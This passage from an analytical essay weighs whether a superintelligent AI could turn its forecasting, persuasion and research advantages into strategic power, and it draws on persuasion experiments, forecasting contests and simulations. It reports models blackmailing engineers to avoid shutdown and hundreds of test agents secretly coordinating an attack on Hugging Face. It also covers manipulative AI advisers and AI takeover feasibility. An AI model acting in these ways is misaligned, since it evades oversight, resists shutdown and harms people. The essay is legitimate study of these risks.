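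The same problem arises when people refuse to answer questions. In a poll from May 2024, 54.4 per cent of those who responded supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4 per cent of the people contacted had responded. Without any assumption about the others, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 per cent. Different data would help here, since pollsters could follow up some of the people who hadn't answered, or compare earlier polls with election results. But a follow-up can't show how someone who was never visited would have acted after a visit.

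Dominitz and Manski doubt that AI of the current kind will do better than people at choosing credible assumptions, because machine-learning researchers usually assume that missing cases resemble the observed ones. That is a fair criticism of common practice, but a language model trained on the work of economists like Manski could use the more careful methods too. Dominitz and Manski accept that AI may someday find a better approach that nobody can yet imagine. Their stronger point is that even a more intelligent reasoner would still have to make assumptions about what it hasn't observed.

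Experiments on people can supply some of the missing information. If the party tossed a coin for each resident and visited only those whose coin came up heads, the two groups would be alike on average, so the visited group's turnout would be a good estimate of what the other group's turnout would have been after a visit. Technology companies already run such experiments constantly by showing different versions of a page to different users. An AI that talked with millions of people could vary its offers or arguments at random and learn things about their reactions that no archive contains.

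Experiments also have limits. In a trial of whether home visits raise voter turnout, some residents won't open the door and others will move away before the election, so real trials rarely match the ideal. A trial also measures an average. If visits raise turnout by five percentage points, they may have persuaded one person in twenty, or persuaded more people and annoyed some others into staying at home, and the results don't show which residents were affected in which way. Trying both options on the same person at different times can help, but she will have already experienced the first option when she gets the second. Nobody can repeat a war or a coup with the conditions assigned at random.

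### Small errors that grow

If tiny differences in people's circumstances had large effects, Smith's point about chaos would apply to people too, and even a perfect understanding of how they react would not be enough to predict what they do. If errors in a forecast doubled every two days, measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately would extend the useful forecast by only about 20 days, because a factor of a thousand is about ten doublings. Better thinking could avoid adding further errors, but it couldn't make up for missing measurements of the starting point.

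Neil Lawrence made a broader version of this argument in 2016, quoted in Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*. Simulating the world exactly would take an impossible amount of computing, so any intelligent system has to use a simplified model. The simplifications introduce errors, which accumulate along with measurement errors. Lawrence says that beyond some point in the future, things become "too misty to compute any more", and extra computing power doesn't help. He concludes that there is a fundamental limit on how intelligently any system can make decisions.

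Political history may be this sensitive. Sotala quotes a thought experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who ask how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. It would surely have been very different, and no forecaster in 1870 could have known which sperm would reach which egg.

But many errors in predicting people shrink over time. If a woman misses her usual bus, she takes the next one and is at her desk by half past nine. Employers, laws, habits and friends pull people back towards what they normally do. A forecaster who is wrong about her bus can still be right about where she works next month, but might be wrong about whom she marries if she meets her future husband on the later bus.

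Sotala accepts that the limits on prediction are real but points out that people may be far from reaching them. Even if no mind could forecast a political crisis more than two years ahead, an AI that could forecast it one year ahead would have a large advantage over people who could forecast it only three months ahead.

### When people react to a prediction

People, unlike clouds and planets, can also change their behaviour because of a prediction. Suppose a forecaster publishes a prediction that a candidate will win 60 per cent of the vote. Some of her supporters decide that she doesn't need them and stay at home, so she gets only 54 per cent.

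Sometimes a forecaster can allow for this. Suppose a candidate gets 54 per cent of the vote when the published forecast is 60 per cent, and each extra percentage point in the forecast lowers her result by 0.4 points. Publishing 54 per cent would then give her 56.4 per cent, but publishing 55.7 per cent would give her 55.7 per cent. Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that such a matching figure always exists if the result changes without sudden jumps as the published forecast changes. Better thinking can therefore remove some errors of this kind if the forecaster knows how people will react.

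Even a superhuman AI can't correctly predict the choices of someone who hears its forecasts and is determined to prove them wrong. If a man resolves to order tea whenever the forecast is coffee, and coffee whenever it is tea, no forecast he hears will be correct. A forecaster could still be right by keeping the prediction secret, which someone using predictions to gain power would usually want to do.

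Secrecy doesn't solve the problem if people suspect that somebody is predicting them. A football player taking a penalty can toss a coin to decide whether to shoot left or right, and then no goalkeeper can expect to guess correctly more than half the time, however many of her penalties he has studied. People who try to act randomly without a coin usually switch too often, and an AI could exploit the pattern. Using a coin prevents this, but the player then has to shoot to her weaker side about half the time. Most people won't accept that kind of disadvantage in everyday life, so this defence is likely to matter most among opponents who know they are in a contest. Records of how they behaved before they knew would then be a poor guide to what they do next.

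### Plans that need less prediction

These errors add up when a plan depends on several predictions. If a plan requires ten independent predictions to be correct, and each is 90 per cent reliable, the plan succeeds with probability 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35 per cent. For the whole plan to succeed 90 per cent of the time, each prediction would have to be about 99 per cent reliable. This calculation underestimates the plan's chance of success if the errors tend to occur together. In the extreme case, where the ten predictions are always all correct or all wrong, the plan succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

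It also assumes that the planner decides everything in advance and gives up after one mistake, which few competent people do. Suppose instead that the planner checks whether each step worked and, if it didn't, can try one other approach that is also 90 per cent reliable. Each step now succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the whole plan about 90 per cent of the time, even with no better predictions, because the plan can survive a wrong one.

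Keeping alternatives open has a similar effect. If a lobbyist needs one more vote and can approach only one senator, who has a 60 per cent chance of agreeing, she has a 40 per cent chance of failing. If she can approach three such senators and their decisions are independent, she has about a 94 per cent chance of getting at least one vote, even though she can't predict whose it will be.

Some plans hardly need prediction. A chess player with a forced checkmate will win whichever reply her opponent chooses. A bidder with much more money than anyone else can win an auction without guessing what the others will offer. Kahneman and Klein describe poker and warfare as highly uncertain activities in which good moves still reliably improve the chances of success. An AI could likewise do well over many decisions without knowing how any one of them would turn out. This weakens Lawrence's conclusion,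 because a limit on how far ahead anyone can see is a less strict limit on how well they can choose.

The reply works best when failures do little harm and the planner has time to notice them. A company that tests two advertisements can drop the worse one the next day, but a failed attempt to bribe a general may alert the whole army. If each failure put the target on guard, so that the second attempt worked only half the time, each step would succeed 95 per cent of the time and the ten-step plan only about 60 per cent. Preparing alternatives also takes money and effort. An AI that already had ample resources could therefore tolerate many wrong predictions, while one that had to act once, in secret and with few resources would need its predictions to be right.

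## Does knowing a person make it easier to persuade them?

A model of a person is most useful to someone seeking power if it helps change what that person does. Geoffrey Hinton expects AI to be very good at this. In an interview quoted in TechRadar's *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation*, he said that language models have learned to manipulate people by predicting the next word in documents on the web, because those documents contain so much manipulation. He added that studies had found AI about as good as a person at manipulating someone, and better if both could see the target's Facebook page.

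Researchers can test the part about the Facebook page by comparing how well the same AI persuades people when it has facts about them and when it doesn't. If the facts make little difference, an AI that persuades well must do so for some other reason, such as wide knowledge, fast writing or a better choice of arguments.

### Debates with and without personal facts

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that closely fits Hinton's description, though the AI saw answers to a short survey instead of a Facebook page. The 900 participants stated their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Each then rated a proposition, such as that students should have to wear school uniforms, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They debated it for ten minutes against another participant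 or GPT-4, then rated it again. In half the debates against each type of opponent, the opponent received the six facts about the participant. Each of the four conditions had 150 debates.

| Opponent | Had the six facts | Odds of greater agreement with the opponent, compared with an uninformed human |
|---|---|---|
| Human | No | (baseline) |
| Human | Yes | 16% lower, not statistically significant |
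| GPT-4 | No | 22% higher, not statistically significant |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 81% higher |

Leaving out ties, GPT-4 with the facts was more persuasive than an uninformed human about 64 per cent of the time. But some of that difference could come from comparing an AI with a human, so to isolate the effect of the information we have to compare GPT-4 with and without the facts. Its odds of being more persuasive than an uninformed human were 1.81 with the facts and 1.22 without them. Dividing the first by the second gives about 1.49, so the facts raised the odds by about 49 per cent.

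That estimate is very uncertain. The original article reported it as statistically significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew this claim in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The corrected 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 3 per cent reduction in the odds to a 128 per cent increase, so the facts may have helped a great deal or not at all. Some researchers still cite the larger figure, 81 per cent, as if it measured personalisation alone. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), for example, describes it as the gain over a persuader without personal data and presents it as a sign of consensus.

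### Personalisation against other methods

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of personal information more precisely, in a much larger study. In it, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

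The researchers tried three ways of using personal information. In the simplest, the model's instructions included the participant's initial opinion and her reasons for it. In the second, they trained models on earlier persuasive conversations, along with these opinions and nine facts about each person, such as age and party. In the third, a separate program used all this information to predict which of several possible replies would persuade her most, and sent that one. On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 points, and no method added more than one point in any of the experiments.

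| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personalisation | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.94 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.50 |

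Choosing among 12 replies is a form of search, and it increased persuasion partly by selecting replies with more factual claims. Across instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so personalisation had about the same effect as one or two extra claims. Models told to use psychological techniques, such as appealing to the listener's moral values or sympathetically drawing out her experiences, persuaded less than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. This is evidence against Hinton's picture of an AI that persuades people by playing on their emotions, at least on political opinions.

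The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims rated accurate in fact-checking fell from 78 to 62 per cent. However, telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims.

The experiment has two limits as a test of whether modeling individuals makes them easier to persuade. A few survey answers are far less than the full personal history that Harari had in mind, and a richer record might help more. Every model could also read what the participant wrote during the conversation and respond to her objections, so the 0.43 points measure only what prior information adds beyond what a model can learn in nine minutes of conversation.

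### Shorter messages

A persuader who sends a single message can't learn from the replies, so prior information might matter more. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* describes seven experiments on advertising, politics and health in which ChatGPT tailored messages to people's psychological traits, and these messages influenced their attitudes and intentions. But *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that other large studies found tailoring had little benefit over a strong general prompt.

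Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, tested personalised donation appeals with real money. In two experiments, with 658 and 642 participants, people read six short posts asking for donations to cancer charities and divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some posts suited the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some were general, and some suited a very different kind of person. The clearer result in the first experiment was that posts aimed at the wrong kind of person raised less, while in the second, personalised posts raised more. Posts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 raised slightly more than posts by people.

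*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, argues that the question should be how best to use a profile rather than whether personalisation can work, because someone with a profile has every option that someone without one has, and more. That is right in principle, but the penalty for mismatched posts shows that using a wrong profile can be worse than using none. This is a practical problem for anyone who relies on digital twins, which are often wrong about how individuals react to something new. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) proposes that using a broader profile will change opinions more than knowing someone's last answer, but it bases this on simulated people, so it remains a hypothesis about real ones.

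### AI against debaters and canvassers

If personal information adds so little, an AI might beat skilled humans without it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 text conversations. The researchers told the models, including several versions of Claude and GPT, to persuade by giving information. They did not test the effect of giving the models a profile of the listener.

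The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy positions that everyone would argue for, spent about eight paid hours on research, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more on a 100-point scale than a chat unrelated to politics did. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and ordinary participants by 8.2.

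The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed how far each of their conversations had moved the listener and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards the debaters made about 54 per cent more factual claims, but the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The AI lost its lead when the researchers limited it to about the debaters' message length and speed. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken 95 seconds over each, while the AI had written 294 words and started almost at once. Under the limits, the difference between the AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

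This is close to an equal-thinking test, and the AI didn't show a quality advantage. It made about 12 factual claims per conversation when slowed and about 37 at full speed, while the figures for coaching imply that the debaters made between four and five. If anything, the debaters persuaded people more with each claim. An equally fast writer who knew little would soon have run out of things to say, so the AI's lead came from a speed advantage and a data advantage together. It did not come from knowing the individual, and there is no sign that it came from choosing better arguments, though models released since May 2026 may choose better ones.

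The set-up also somewhat exaggerated the difference in speed. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and the human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaigner with a file of prepared answers would have been faster.

### From opinions to actions

In the last of the four experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking for about ten minutes. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The share of people who gave anything was only six percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, so most of the AI's lead came from larger gifts.

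Nobody slowed the AI down in this experiment, so we can't assume that it won for the same reason as in the debates. A study of petitions gives some reason to doubt that it did. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models talk with 14,779 people in Britain about real petitions on subjects such as child poverty and facial recognition. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

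The strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Facts about the issue worked well on opinions but were the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, adding 16.2 points. The most effective let the model combine all the others, including emotional appeals and asking for small commitments first, and added 23.7 points. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, while most of the added signatures came from people who already supported it.

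An AI may therefore draw on different abilities to change an opponent's opinion and to get a supporter to act. The first seems to depend on having many claims to make, and the second more on prompting the supporter to do what she already favours. Hinton's point that models have learned persuasion from human text is more plausible for the second task, since people have long written about the techniques that worked. But the small differences between strategies suggest that a model needs no rare skill to use them.

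### When knowing the person would help

The number of claims may matter because it makes up for not knowing the listener. Suppose there are ten arguments for a policy, and each voter would respond to only one of them. A persuader who knows nothing about the voter and has time for one argument will succeed one time in ten. With a perfect model of the voter, she would succeed every time. But if she has time for all ten arguments, she will succeed every time with or without the model.

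Hackenburg and colleagues mention this as one of three possible explanations for their results with debaters. The other two are that each claim persuades a little by itself, and that people take a long list of claims as a sign of a strong case. Their data can't show which explanation is right. The first would fit the larger estimate from Salvi's debates, where GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences at each stage and so had to choose its points carefully, but that estimate is too uncertain to settle the question.

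Tailoring can also achieve only so much if people respond in similar ways. Hackenburg and colleagues divided people into 49 groups by politics, personality and other traits, and found that the same approach gave the AI a statistically significant lead over human persuaders in 45 of them.

Knowing people could help more in choosing whom to talk to than in choosing what to say. Suppose a campaign has time for 1,000 conversations in a large town where one resident in five supports its petition. A conversation raises the chance of signing by 30 percentage points for supporters and by 10 points for everyone else. If the campaign picks residents at random, it gains about 140 signatures. If it talks only to supporters, it gains about 300, even if it says the same things. To find them, it needs only a rough estimate of one trait, which AI can often make from little data, rather than a detailed model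 of each person.

A single fact can also give someone power over a person without persuading her of anything. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports Hinton's concern about language models that tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being switched off, a tactic he thinks they picked up from internet text. A blackmailer needs to know something damaging about one particular person, and an email may be enough. None of the persuasion trials measured such threats, so they are no evidence that private records are harmless.

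So the trials are evidence against one way that data could give an AI power, which is by letting it model each person in detail to win them over. If a person will talk for ten minutes, a well-informed stranger can persuade them nearly as well as someone who knows them. A detailed model of a person would be most useful when the AI has one short chance to influence someone important, such as a message to a general who will read only two lines. The trials provide little evidence about that case.

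### Acting against one's own interests

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, was only about persuading people to act against their own self-interest, so the 2026 experiments don't refute it, even though the AI beat champions and professionals by clear margins. Someone who gives 50 pence to Save the Children may be glad to have helped, and the people who signed petitions because of an AI mostly already agreed with the petitions. The debaters also typed alone, without the teammates or simple tools that the prediction allows.

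Narayanan and Kapoor's reason for it, that trained people are already close to the limit, has less support. The AI moved opinions about 50% further than the elite debaters did, and none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the debaters lacked only speed, which a tool can supply. A file of prepared answers might close part of the gap. But if a debater could keep up only by letting a language model write her messages, she would be adding little herself, as they accept is the case in chess.

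A fair test would have an AI and trained persuaders each try to talk people into something that plainly harms them, such as a bad bet, with the researchers repaying any losses. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which AI persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories, which comes closer to harming them than persuading them to give to charity does.

### Long relationships, high stakes and people on their guard

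All these trials used brief contact between strangers, and the effects faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants about the same issues again, a median of ten months after they had talked. The AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

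An AI that someone consults every day could renew its influence before it faded. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post, argues that this makes an adviser more dangerous than a salesman. If the advice is nearly always good, trusting it is in the listener's interest, and she has little reason to check the one recommendation that serves somebody else. Years of conversation would also give the adviser a far richer record of the listener than any of the trials used. But trust could equally protect people, because an AI that is much more persuasive than a stranger may not be more persuasive than a friend or a family doctor.

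The stakes in these trials were also low. People may sign a petition or give away pennies after a pleasant chat and still refuse to change their vote, hand over their savings or break the law. None of the trials shows how quickly an AI's influence shrinks as the listener has more to lose.

Participants had little reason to be suspicious. Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell them whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The researchers cite work in which labelling messages as AI-written did not make them less persuasive, and in Salvi's debates, people who thought their opponent was an AI moved further towards the opponent's side. But a label only identifies the writer, and a warning that the writer is trying to manipulate the reader might have more effect. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) describes an experiment in which people often failed to notice personalised advertisements in a chatbot's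 replies, but trusted the chatbot less when it disclosed them.

People might also have their own AI adviser, which could check 37 claims in seconds. This could weaken an advantage that depends on making claims faster than people can check them. Participants were poor at spotting false claims themselves, and their sense of whether a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false. Most of the persuader's claims would remain after the false ones were removed, so the adviser would also have to supply the facts that the persuader had left out. None of these trials gave the listener an AI adviser. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides used AI, the companies that build the models could influence the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

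## From cognitive advantage to strategic power

Persuasion succeeds as soon as the listener agrees, but most things people compete for take longer. An AI trying to dominate an industry or win a war would need experiments, materials, workers and permission, and its opponents would try to stop it. Faster or better thinking reduces some of these obstacles much more than others.

### Waiting for experiments

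Suppose that developing a new battery takes people ten years. They spend eight of those years thinking, calculating and writing, and two waiting for physical experiments to finish. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster does the eight years of thinking in about three days, but it still waits two years for the experiments. If a fraction *w* of a project is waiting and everything else goes *s* times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

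1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*) / *s*)

With *w* = 0.2 and *s* = 1,000, the overall speedup is 4.98. Thinking ten times faster already gives a speedup of 3.6, and the speedup stays below five however fast the thinking gets. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made a similar point in 1967 about programs that can only partly run in parallel.

The limit depends heavily on the kind of project. If only 1 per cent of the time is spent waiting, as it might be when writing software that a computer can test in seconds, thinking a thousand times faster makes the whole project 91 times faster. Copies of the AI can help too, since ten laboratories can test ten materials in the time one takes to test one. But copies can't run a second experiment early if its design depends on the result of the first.

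Better thinking could shorten the wait for experiments, which faster thinking alone can't do. If an AI chose its experiments so well that it needed only a quarter of them, it would wait six months instead of two years, and the battery would arrive about twenty times sooner than with human researchers.

Planning experiments better can save a lot of time. Suppose one of a machine's 1,024 parts is faulty, and a one-day test can show whether any chosen group of parts contains the fault. Testing the parts one at a time takes about 512 days on average. Testing half of them, then half of the group that contains the fault, and so on, takes ten days with the same equipment and initial information. But good engineers already test by halves when they can, so the time an AI would save depends on how many experiments people now waste.

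### A simulated researcher

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, compared simulated researchers that differ only in how well they choose what to test. Each researcher has a list of hypotheses, some of which would improve its results, and tests them one at a time. Confirming a hypothesis can unlock others that depend on it. Every test takes the same time for all researchers.

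Luuk represents intelligence by a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β, the researcher picks the most valuable hypothesis available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction *r* of the list is productive, its chance of picking a productive hypothesis is

β + (1 − β)*r*

An ordinary researcher in the simulation has a β of 0.1 and a superintelligent one has 0.9. If half of the hypotheses on the list are productive, their chances of picking a productive one are 55 and 95 per cent, so the superintelligent researcher progresses about 1.7 times faster. If only one hypothesis in a hundred is productive, their chances are about 11 and 90 per cent, and the superintelligent researcher progresses about 8 times faster.

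Luuk then ran the full simulation, in which the list changes as the researchers work through it. The times below are averages over 100 runs, and one unit is the time a quick test takes.

| Case | Ordinary researcher | Superintelligent researcher | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in place, no useless hypotheses added | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| The same, with three useless hypotheses for each real one | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
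| Little knowledge at the start, nine useless hypotheses for each real one | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| The same, but ten key steps need approval | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Little knowledge, nine useless hypotheses for each real one, and tests 100 times slower | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |

In the easy case, even random choices often succeed, so greater intelligence helps little. Adding useless hypotheses raises the superintelligent researcher's advantage from 1.8 to 7.5 because the ordinary researcher wastes more tests, while the superintelligent researcher's own time hardly changes. The advantage is even larger with slow tests, but the superintelligent researcher then takes about 93 times as long as it does with quick tests.

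The sizes of these advantages come from Luuk's choice of β and don't measure anything about real researchers. An ordinary researcher who chooses well a tenth of the time is at most ten times slower than one who always chooses well. When Luuk set the weaker researcher's β at 0.009 instead, the advantage in the third case rose from 8.6 to 54.5.

The simulation also excludes much of what better thinking might do for research. Each test covers one hypothesis, so a researcher can't rule out half of the hypotheses with a single test. Luuk considers that a superintelligent researcher might invent better instruments, or tests that cover several hypotheses at once, and answers that it would have to test those inventions too. That is true, but the researcher would do this testing once and save time on every later experiment. Luuk acknowledges that later tests could become much faster and that the simulation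 doesn't capture this.

The row with approvals adds time spent waiting for people, with each approval taking as long as twenty tests. These waits lengthen the ordinary researcher's work by about 60 per cent and make the superintelligent researcher's almost five times as long. A researcher that wastes little time loses proportionally more when it has to wait, although it still finishes first. This assumes it can't get around the approvals, for example by persuading the person who grants them.

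### Limits that leave most questions open

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would apply to any superintelligence:

- **Physics.** No signal travels faster than light, and there are limits on how fast a computer can run, how much information fits in a given space and how little energy it takes to erase a bit. A message from London to Sydney and back takes at least 0.11 seconds. To a mind a million times faster than ours, that would feel like 31 hours.
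- **Real time.** An experiment on a living body, an economy or the weather takes as long as it takes, unless a simulation is precise enough to replace it. Large simulations take time too.
- **Physical manipulation.** Some arrangements of matter are impossible with finite space and energy. Making the others takes time, energy and materials.
- **Ignorance.** Knowledge is incomplete and no measurement is perfectly precise, which limits both prediction and control.
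- **Complexity.** Some problems need an impractical amount of computing in the worst case. Approximate answers are often good enough, however. A delivery company can do well with a short route even if it can't find the shortest one.
- **Logic.** Turing proved that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove.

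Genewein and colleagues admit that we can't easily tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular feat, such as curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain, or restoring the climate and biodiversity of pre-industrial times.

One reason is that the limits we can calculate are extremely generous. At room temperature, a 100-megawatt data centre that used the minimum possible energy to erase each bit could erase about 3.5 × 10<sup>28</sup> bits a second. If the brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, which is Erdil's rough figure, and each operation erases a thousand bits, that would be enough to match the computation of about 35 billion brains. Engineers will hit many other problems long before they reach this limit.

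The limits that would apply sooner are much harder to calculate. No known law of physics makes human aging inevitable. But showing that a treatment adds thirty years to people's lives would take decades, unless researchers had evidence that a blood test or some other early sign reliably predicts the final result. A superintelligence might find that evidence in existing medical records, or it might have to wait for new evidence, as human researchers would.

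### Forecasting tournaments

Recent contests and incidents show more directly how AI systems turn their advantages into results. On 5 September 2026, an AI won a seasonal Metaculus Cup, a contest run by the forecasting website Metaculus, for the first time. Hundreds of entrants had forecast such things as the price of Brent crude oil and whether an EU country would restrict the building of data centres. AIs also came second and fifth, with people third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. In the summer 2025 contest, a bot run by Metaculus had come 37th of 551, according to *ai forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*.

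Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitics. The Cup isn't a good test of this prediction, because its entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters and not all of its questions are about geopolitics.

Metaculus had run a closer test between January and April. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions that the best bots answered, and Metaculus combined each side's forecasts into a team forecast. The bot team scored 1.25 points per question worse than the professional team. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 4.87 points worse to 2.37 points better, so neither team clearly won. Nine of the ten professionals still did better individually than every bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team had scored 20 points worse than the professionals.

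A result this close fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. But the bots gained almost 19 points in about a year, and another gain half as large would put them clearly ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* warns against expecting miracles but doesn't rule out further "normal-sized gains".

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports a similar result on the institute's own benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that some of the benchmark's questions about real-world events are really questions about standard data, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Sports records are a good guide to that, but a new kind of political crisis may have few comparable cases.

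The bots' success seems to come mainly from speed and data. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who has been working with the AI company Preseen writes that AI generally has worse judgement than people, and that its main advantage is being able to do a week's research in half an hour. Preseen's agents read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. People often rely on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, while an AI can look up how often similar events have happened for almost every part of a forecast.

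Using more bots helped much less. In Metaculus's test, the best bot alone scored about 4.5 points worse than the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored about 2 points worse, a difference that could be due to chance. Teams of thirty or more did clearly worse than the small teams because the extra bots were weaker forecasters.

It is harder to say what makes one bot better than another. Hindustan Times describes start-ups that give their bots paywalled data, have models from different companies debate a question, or have a bot practise on past events with only the information available at the time. Yet one man in Texas, Jeffrey Liang, built the Cup's winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, beating four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. The contests also don't measure how professionals would do with the same documents and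 unlimited time, so they can't rule out that the bots have some advantage in judgement.

Good forecasts can make money, which is one route to power. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in its history. With so many people trading, luck probably contributed to a result this extreme. FutureSearch, whose AI came fifth in the Cup, had gained 6 per cent on $100,000 since June. The larger return couldn't continue for long, because other traders have to lose what the AI wins, and another seven months at the same rate would turn $1.94 million into over $100 billion.

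Forecasts are less useful for deciding what to do. A government considering compulsory vaccination needs to know what will happen with and without the policy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there expected the systems to improve gradually on these questions, but thought they were still worse than top superforecasters. An AI could therefore be excellent at predicting a war without knowing much about how to win it.

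### Attacks by one agent and by many

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has a practice computer network on which a complete attack takes 32 steps. In its April and May 2026 results, the best models completed the attack on some attempts but not all. If each step were independent and allowed only one try, a model would need about a 98 per cent chance of success at each step to complete half of its attacks.

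We can't tell from these results which advantage produced them. A model has read more about software than any security expert and works faster, but choosing the next step also takes judgement. The equal-thinking test could separate these advantages.

Running more copies could partly make up for unreliability. A model that completes three attacks in ten would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 97 per cent of the time. But alert defenders might respond to the first failed attempt by blocking the method the other copies were about to use.

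An incident in July 2026 showed that many agents can also work together. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported on it in August. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were taking a test of their hacking ability, and each was supposed to work alone. They found a way to exchange messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test scored them.

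The number of agents and the information they shared clearly contributed, since they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, about 60 per agent. But nobody ran the same attack with ten agents for comparison. The attack may have needed hundreds of agents working on different parts of the problem, or one agent may have made an important discovery that the rest copied.

The incident gives limited support to Karnofsky's assumption that large numbers of AIs could coordinate against people. These agents came from one developer and were taking the same test, so they had little reason to oppose one another. They also depended on OpenAI's computers throughout, and OpenAI moved to contain them once it discovered what they had done. Breaking into a company takes far less power than resisting everyone who wants to switch the agents off.

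### Research that speeds up research

An advantage in AI research could be especially important, because better AI might help people build still better AI. But in September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of this research.

The delay calculation shows how this could happen even if AI is much faster than people at many research tasks. To make a project go twice as fast, a company has to halve the time it takes. If AI did 40 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would go only 1.67 times faster. The remaining time might go on training runs, waiting for computers to become available, or people deciding what to try next. But the models might also be poor at judging which experiments are worth running, and we can't tell from Anthropic's finding alone which explanation is right.

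A smaller acceleration could still be valuable. A company whose research went 1.5 times faster for two years would be a year ahead of where it would otherwise have been. But its rivals might have the same tools, and then it would gain no lead over them.

Genewein and colleagues describe technological progress as a race between AI's growing contribution to research and the growing effort that each new advance requires. Suppose research effort grows by 50 per cent a year, the effort needed for each advance grows by 40 per cent a year, and the pace of progress is research effort divided by the effort needed for each advance. The pace then rises by about 7 per cent a year and doubles in ten years. If the two growth rates are swapped, it halves in ten years. After one year the two cases would be hard to tell apart, because the pace would have risen or fallen by only about 7 per cent. The lack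 of a twofold acceleration in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about what will happen over a decade.

### How long a lead lasts

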